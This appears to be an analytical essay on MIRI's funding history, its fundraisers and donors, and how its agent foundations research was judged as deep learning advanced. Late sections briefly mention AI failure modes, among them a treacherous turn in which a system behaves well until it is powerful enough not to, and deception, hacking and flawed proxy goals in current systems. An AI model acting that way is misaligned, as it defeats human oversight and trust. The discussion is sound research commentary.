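Cryptocurrency made up about 42% of contributions to MIRI in 2017. On 30 May an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a blockchain network with its own currency, gave $1.01 million, which MIRI had not expected. Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, gave either $763,970 or $764,970 in December (MIRI published both figures). Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin. The professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley gave $295,899 in bitcoin by matching other people's donations. Together these gifts come to about $2.44 million, nearly all the cryptocurrency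 MIRI received that year, according to the totals in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018).

In 2013, Jed McCaleb's gift of another cryptocurrency, Ripple, had provided about a third of MIRI's contributions. In 2018, a second anonymous Ethereum investor, based in Canada, gave $1.02 million. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes this as the organization's largest single donation from an individual up to then.

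The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, also became a major funder. It gave MIRI $200,000 in 2017 and awarded it $600,000 in 2019. MIRI expected another $600,000 in early 2020 and included that amount in its reserve estimate, but the grant came to $300,000.

If BERI paid its 2019 award in full that year, it and Open Philanthropy provided about 64% of the contributions MIRI received in 2019. In 2015, all grants had provided about a tenth. MIRI thus depended more on a few institutions, whose staff could ask it questions in private, and less on donors who relied on published assessments.

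In 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to provide half of MIRI's budget, and its share was predicted to be 60% in 2020 and 2021. In both 2018 and 2019, however, its payments covered only about 38% of MIRI's spending, partly because MIRI spent more than it had planned. Open Philanthropy's share of contributions rose from 21% in 2017 to 51% in 2019, because it gave more while all other donors together gave about half as much in 2019 as in 2017.

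### Growth plans and fundraising targets

| Fundraiser | Targets | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Several, of which it reached the first two | $632,011 | 263 |
| Winter 2015 | Several | $328,148 | Not reported |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000, $1 million and $1.25 million | $595,947 | About 250 |
| December 2017 | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 |
| November–December 2018 | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 |
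| December 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | At least 259 |

In 2016 MIRI had seven technical research staff and planned to stop growing at 13 to 17, the team size it had described to Open Philanthropy. Its autumn fundraiser fell about $160,000 short of its lowest target, but further donations made up the difference by 22 December.

By late 2017 MIRI had dropped this ceiling. It was starting new lines of research that needed software engineers, whom it found easier to recruit than mathematicians able to work independently. MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten research staff over two years and to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It told long-time supporters that this might be a good year to consider funding other projects, since its reserves were much stronger. The fundraiser brought in twice its highest target.

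MIRI used the extra money to grow faster than planned. By its own count, it spent about $3.75 million in 2018, a third more than forecast. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists, hosted nine research interns for about $170,000, raised some salaries, and spent about $300,000 more than planned on a new office. By December 2019 it had added eight research staff, with a ninth due in February, so it had nearly met its hiring goal.

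The 2018 targets came from a simple rule, that MIRI should raise enough each year to pay for the next. MIRI (2018) had received about $4.3 million by 25 November and expected to spend between $4.4 million and $5.5 million in 2019, most likely $4.8 million. The targets were the amounts still missing:

$4.8 million − $4.3 million = $0.5 million

$5.5 million − $4.3 million = $1.2 million.

The fundraiser passed the lower target and got about two-thirds of the way from there to the higher one. But MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, so it had not raised enough in 2018 to pay for the next year.

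MIRI (2019) expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 and wanted to hire around ten more research staff by the end of 2021. Its 2019 fundraiser raised only 60% of its $1 million target. The shortfall of about $400,000 turned out to matter little, because two months later Open Philanthropy awarded its largest grant to MIRI. The shortfall was about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy would then provide each year.

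### Whether the assessments moved donations

The table lists the assessments alongside donations to MIRI from everyone except Open Philanthropy, which is excluded because its own assessment clearly affected its giving. The figures for 2015 to 2018 come from MIRI's reviews, and those for 2019 come from its tax return.

| Year | Assessments | Contributions from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute's panel funds MIRI's agenda | $1.58 million |
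| 2016 | September: Open Philanthropy's critical reviews, followed by praise for logical induction. December: recommendations to donors | $1.79 million |
| 2017 | Mid-year: Dewey's one-in-ten estimate. October: Open Philanthropy reports a very positive review | $4.60 million |
| 2018 | September: Ngo's criticism. Year's end: Larks stops donating | About $3.7 million |
| 2019 | Year's end: Larks again objects to the secrecy | About $2.2 million |

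In 2016, MIRI opened its autumn fundraiser ten days after telling supporters about that year's critical reviews. The drive fell short, and MIRI wrote in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) that it did not know whether donors were waiting until the end of the year or support was in serious decline. December's donations showed that support was not in serious decline. MIRI received about $430,000 that month, more than in either of the two previous Decembers, although it had run winter fundraisers in those years and ran none in 2016. The autumn drive and December together brought in about $1.03 million, slightly more than the two fundraisers of 2015.

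A few large gifts could hide a loss of ordinary support. Excluding gifts from Open Philanthropy, Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, and the anonymous $219,000 given in 2015, contributions rose about 17%, from $1.20 million in 2015 to $1.40 million in 2016. If the reviews discouraged some donors, gifts from others more than made up for the loss.

Donor loyalty is probably part of the reason. MIRI calculated in *2016 in review* (2017) that it had kept 89% of its 2015 funders' money, compared with an average of 46% for US charities in recent years. It kept only 45% of the funders, which was normal, so those who stayed must have included many of the larger donors. These donors had often followed MIRI for years and may have trusted their own opinion of it more than a few reviews.

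MIRI thought the December recommendations from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Daniel Dewey, Nick Beckstead and others might also have motivated some donors, but its data suggested that existing supporters had waited to give and that there had been no late rush of new ones. The reviews, the grant and *Logical Induction* arrived within a week of one another, so the yearly totals don't show their separate effects.

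In 2017, the first anonymous Ethereum gift came before both Dewey's essay and Open Philanthropy's October grant, so neither can explain it. Buterin's gift came after them, during what MIRI called a market high. He may have known about the favourable review, but MIRI gave no reason for his donation when announcing it. Excluding cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy's funding, contributions rose to about $2.15 million from at most $1.79 million in 2016. This is steady growth, with no visible drop after Dewey's estimate or surge after the October grant.

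In the month it opened its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private. The drive raised $1.55 million less than the 2017 fundraiser, but falling cryptocurrency prices can explain the whole difference. Cryptocurrency made up 66% of the money in 2017 and about 6% in 2018, while other donations rose from about $850,000 to $895,000.

That comparison makes the 2018 result look slightly better than it was. Matching campaigns provided about 37% of the total, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), and may have hidden a fall in what supporters gave themselves. The number of new donors over the whole year also fell by 27%, while the number of returning donors grew. Potential new donors would have found it harder than returning donors to judge an organisation that published less. But MIRI announced the policy only in late November, and the end of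 the cryptocurrency boom would also have reduced the number of new donors.

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists eight possible causes of the fundraiser's poor result and says that MIRI did not know how much each had contributed. One was MIRI's publication policy. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy, lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities, or both. MIRI also noted that a review of the year's alignment research had cited these concerns prominently. This is the most direct evidence that the difficulty of assessing MIRI cost it donations.

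The effect on the 2019 fundraiser was probably modest. It raised about $351,000 less than in 2018, when a campaign by poker players matched $229,000 of donations to MIRI. MIRI had no comparable campaign in 2019, so all the other causes together account for about $120,000 of the drop, unless one of them also explains why MIRI lost the matching funds.

Some of those causes do little to explain the fall between 2018 and 2019. Cryptocurrency had contributed only about $57,000 to the 2018 drive, so low prices could not have reduced donations much further, although some donors did say they were waiting for prices to recover. A change in US tax law that gave some people less reason to donate was already in force in 2018. MIRI also thought that some donors might see less need for their money because its budget had grown so much, that others had left well-paid jobs to work on good causes directly,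 and that it had encouraged people to give early. Chance also played a part, since one to four large donors usually decided the result of a fundraiser, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

The fall over the whole of 2019 was larger, from about $3.7 million to $2.2 million, excluding Open Philanthropy. The second Ethereum investor and the Long-Term Future Fund had together given $1.55 million in 2018, of which $529,000 came from the Fund. If neither gave much in 2019, that would be enough to explain the fall. The yearly totals do not show whether either gave much that year, or whether the secrecy influenced them.

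### What the totals leave out

Funding for AI safety grew throughout these years. MIRI credited much of its growth in 2015 to the interest that followed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's conference. Open Philanthropy, BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund all began supporting the field between 2015 and 2017. MIRI's income could therefore rise even if its reputation held it back. The critical reviews may have slowed that growth, but records of the money MIRI received cannot measure this effect.

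The accounts also don't record people who read the reviews and decided never to give. Larks said publicly why he had stopped, but most donors did not explain their decisions, and even MIRI had to guess at their reasons.

From 2017, donations were also weaker evidence of what donors thought of agent foundations. MIRI wanted most of its new staff to do engineering work on the newer, mostly unpublished research, and it was hiring much more slowly for agent foundations. A donor could have given in 2018 because of the new projects, Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk, or gratitude for earlier work, without having any view on logical uncertainty.

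MIRI's largest gift came in 2021, five months after it admitted that its main research since 2017 was not making enough progress. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that the anonymous Ethereum investor who had donated in 2017 gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. That was more than Open Philanthropy's general-support grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 combined.

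## How the judgements fared as deep learning advanced

The people who assessed MIRI in 2016 and 2017 had to guess what kind of AI would come next and how soon. A decade of progress in deep learning has since tested some of those guesses. It mostly supports the sceptics' doubts that agent foundations would become useful in time, but gives less support to the hope that the research they preferred would be enough.

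### Transformative AI within 20 years

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's technical advisors thought agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, had not arrived by the end of 2026. But its arrival by 2036 looks much more likely than it did in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky put the chance, by any method, at 10% or more.

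Deep learning has remained the main route towards general AI. Richard Ngo, who had criticised MIRI's approach in 2018, began publishing a retrospective on alignment research, *What just happened?*, in August 2026. He considers Paul Christiano's forecast of prosaic AGI vindicated, because developers have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo also reports that Christiano and others take seriously the possibility of an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress explodes without extra hardware, though Ngo himself does not expect one.

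MIRI's own expectations moved in the same direction. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI assumed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was nine years until general AI, or about 2032 (MIRI 2024). The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person forecast 52. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI wrote that AI that can do anything a person can seemed within reach of machine learning.

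Nobody can fully test the advisors' claim until transformative AI arrives, but the claim now matters much more to a donor. Suppose a donor thinks agent foundations has a 2% chance of being useful if deep learning produces transformative AI by 2036, and a 20% chance otherwise. If the donor gives early arrival a 10% probability, the overall chance is

(10% × 2%) + (90% × 20%) = 18.2%.

If the donor raises that probability to 80%, the overall chance falls to

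(80% × 2%) + (20% × 20%) = 5.6%.

The donor has not changed their mind about the research at all, only about when and how advanced AI will come.

### MIRI's later verdicts

When MIRI's leaders eventually ended their support, they gave a reason much like the advisors'. In a 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time because AI was advancing so fast. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and considered keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's financial umbrella before deciding to part. Abram Demski, who had by then been out of a job for over a month, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

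Lack of time may not have been the only reason. By then MIRI was campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, and one reader asked why it would drop the kind of research that a halt would give people time to do. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good on balance that the research existed.

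MIRI had not come to favour the research that the advisors preferred, either. In January 2024 it wrote that most work in the field avoided the central difficulties or assumed them away. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should stop attempting technical alignment and first find ways to make human minds more capable. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. By December 2024 MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research.

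A harsher verdict from four years earlier concerned a different MIRI project from agent foundations. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the mostly secret research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". That research looked for practical foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network during training. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

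Agent foundations research continued alongside that project, and MIRI named two pieces of it as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a method for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong about the world. Both address the 2014 agenda's problem of an agent that is part of its world.

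When MIRI (2025) appealed for donations, one employee, speaking personally, still defended the team as "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This praise from inside the institute would be more convincing with an example of what those ideas had helped anyone do.

### Uses of the theory in language models

Daniel Dewey wrote in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* that his estimate was most likely to rise if people applied HRAD to current systems, such as AlphaGo. By 2026 the obvious systems to apply it to were large language models.

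MIRI's 2020 and 2024 strategy updates describe no case in which someone used an HRAD theorem to explain a language model's behaviour, predict a failure or make a model safer. The 2020 update does list work by Evan Hubinger on aligning machine-learning systems, including a comparison of 11 proposals, but this was prosaic alignment research, not HRAD.

Ngo, who now works on agent foundations himself, hopes that it will help align neural networks, but he admits that nobody has yet built on results such as MIRI's decision theory in a way that makes their depth obvious. An early contributor, whose work supplied the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs, replied to Ngo that the field had little connection to the AI systems that companies were developing. The contributor loved it as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and let others decide whether it deserved funding. The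 reply is unusually good evidence for the sceptics, because someone who had contributed to the field had good reason to claim more for it.

The influence of ideas is harder to trace than the use of theorems. Another reader argued that concern about deceptive AI systems owed more to theoretical safety research than to machine learning. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, had warned in a 2019 paper that training might produce a system with a goal of its own. If such concepts help researchers notice failures in language models, they support the case for theory as a way of becoming less confused, but they do not meet Dewey's test, which was whether a precise account of good reasoning could help people understand a real system.

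A broader definition of agent foundations would do little to change this. One commenter named several promising lines of theory, including mathematical work on interactions among many agents and using causal diagrams to define an agent. Ngo answered that these two counted as agent foundations. But the commenter had also said that none of the theories was ready to use in practical AI systems.

The lack of a known application is only moderate evidence against HRAD, since few people worked on it and even fewer tried to apply it. Changed expectations about advanced AI are a stronger reason to lower Dewey's original estimate of 25%. Much of that estimate depended on advanced AI looking different from the machine learning of 2017, which now seems less likely.

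### What human feedback achieved

Dewey's preferred alternative was to teach AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback. A simpler, related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way to train language models. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second predicts people will like.

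Ngo illustrates how well this worked with OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022. It had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), yet people preferred its answers to those of a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. ChatGPT used the same techniques later that year. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this, but either explanation supports Dewey's broad family of methods, which included learning from both demonstrations and feedback.

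Dewey had hoped that people would approve a system's reasoning as well as its answers. To build very capable systems this way, Christiano planned to combine many limited systems that each imitated a person. Ngo writes that the engineering soon lost its connection to that plan, and that a developer who cared only about capability would have done much the same work. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that the plan leaves the hard part of the problem in the interactions among the limited systems.

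Christiano wrote in 2023 that by 2017 he had expected human feedback to work well with language models. He had never thought that teaching a model what people like was the hardest part, and was more worried about two problems that would arise later. A system might propose actions too complicated for people to judge, so their approval would reward whatever looked good. Or it might make a treacherous turn, behaving well only until it had enough power to do otherwise. Feedback alone cannot distinguish such a system from an honest one if both give the same answers.

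Both problems were still open in 2026, though some researchers had become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

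*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) also reports less worry than a few years earlier, partly because some old concerns do not apply to language models. It still guesses that researchers have done only about 10–20% of the work, and that at the current pace they will not finish before AI surpasses people. These guesses are personal judgements, as Dewey's were.

### Whether alignment is very hard without a theory

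MIRI's supporters can point to these unsolved problems as signs that alignment without a theory is as hard as they feared. The MIRI employee who defended the agent foundations team argued that MIRI had for years predicted the deception, hacking and pursuit of flawed substitutes for the intended goal seen in current AI systems.

The same failures also fit Dewey's expectation that some dangers would appear first in weaker systems. He and MIRI disagreed about whether people could then fix the underlying problem or would only hide its symptoms, and evidence from current systems cannot settle that for much more capable ones.

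The pace of progress has so far fit the views of Dewey's side better. Ngo thinks Christiano correctly predicted a much more gradual rise in AI capabilities than Yudkowsky originally expected. Christiano noted that AI systems had become useful for research much earlier than a reader of Yudkowsky would have predicted. A gradual rise gives people more chances to learn from mistakes, though they may still fail to learn.

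Clara Collier, reviewing Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, objected that MIRI's argument had hardly changed even though AI had. The most capable systems now learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, and this might make them easier to align. The MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how AI was built, and that deep learning made matters worse because developers grow these systems without understanding how they work inside.

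Even if MIRI is right about the difficulty, its theory might not have been the solution. Ordinary methods could fail while a satisfactory theory of agents remains out of reach or proves hard to apply to neural networks. The unsolved problems are therefore a stronger reason to look beyond current methods than to pursue agent foundations in particular.

### Ngo's case against Open Philanthropy

Ngo thinks agent foundations deserved much more money. He points out that Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but took about eight years to accept them, largely because few prestigious people endorsed them. Karnofsky then gave most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money to prestigious institutions. In 2017 MIRI's share was under 10%, while university groups received almost $10 million. Ngo argues that MIRI's early warnings showed a deep understanding of the problem, and that a "hits-based"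 funder should have supported it lavishly.

Ngo is especially critical of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. He cites a TechCrunch report that donors gave OpenAI only $133 million in total, not the $1 billion its backers had pledged, which would make Open Philanthropy's share more than a fifth rather than 3%. He also thinks that researchers close to Open Philanthropy, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, gave OpenAI credibility as an authority on alignment while their work helped speed up the race to build advanced AI.

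Parts of this account are unfair to Open Philanthropy. Ngo says that MIRI's $500,000 grant in 2016 was to a significant extent payment for taking part in the review, but Open Philanthropy wrote that this reason would not have justified the full amount. He also presents Dewey as deferring to researchers who did not yet take advanced AI seriously, but Dewey relied most on the technical advisors, who did, and gave his own reasons for doubting that the theory would apply. Finally, recognizing a danger early does not show that someone has found the right way to prevent it. Ngo's complaint about prestige applies more strongly to the OpenAI grant, for which Open Philanthropy published no comparable technical review.

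Ngo argues that alignment needs scientific concepts because good theories can hold far beyond the cases that inspired them. Engineers can improve today's systems by trial and error, but they have less reason to trust the result in a system unlike any they have tested. Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at such concepts. Christiano had contrasted prosaic alignment with understanding intelligence, but Ngo thinks he overlooked the possibility that people could build an AI system without relying on an understanding of intelligence and still use such an understanding to align it.

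Ngo acknowledged that he could seem to be promoting his own field, but said he had been fairly dismissive of it during his first five years in AI safety. One reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people might have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject can look messy because nobody understands it yet. He accepted that some subjects stay messy, so his examples show only that a simple theory of intelligence is possible.

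Another reader asked why a better theory of intelligence would not help developers build dangerous systems sooner. Ngo said he had intuitions about why conceptual work would help alignment more, but admitted that he had not yet explained them. Until he does, his case for funding the research is incomplete, even if the theory succeeds.

### Wei Dai on what more money would have bought

Wei Dai replied that Ngo had not considered MIRI's own strategic errors enough. According to Dai, MIRI had planned to have a small team build a self-improving Friendly AI, and more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded an attempt. When Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016, Dai cited MIRI's statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a later conversation in which Jessica Taylor told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI.

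Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) explains why he thought the plan was bad even if alignment turned out to be technically easy. A small team could overlook problems that were hard to recognise, so it could never be confident enough to switch the system on. If it did so anyway and succeeded, a few people would hold enormous power without most of the world's agreement. Dai also thought the plan had encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

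Other participants disputed his history. One, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered the central plan as making technical progress, building a public research field and helping decision-makers think more clearly. Steven Byrnes argued that MIRI's warnings about powerful AI, rather than its plan to build it, might have drawn others into the race. He added that a bad plan could still be better than the alternatives.

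MIRI's 2020 update somewhat supports Dai's judgement for the years after 2016. In it, Soares wrote that MIRI wanted projects with a real chance of leading to the first general AI systems "being built on alignable foundations". He did not say that MIRI would build those systems itself.

Ngo answered that MIRI's plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations. If the theory proved too hard, MIRI would have had no dangerous system to run. That is a fair defence of the theoretical work, but it is less clear that more money would have gone to it. As MIRI's income grew from 2017, it put most of its new hiring into the engineering research that Soares later judged to have largely failed. A larger grant in 2016 might have paid for more agent foundations work, or it might have brought the engineering research forward by a year.
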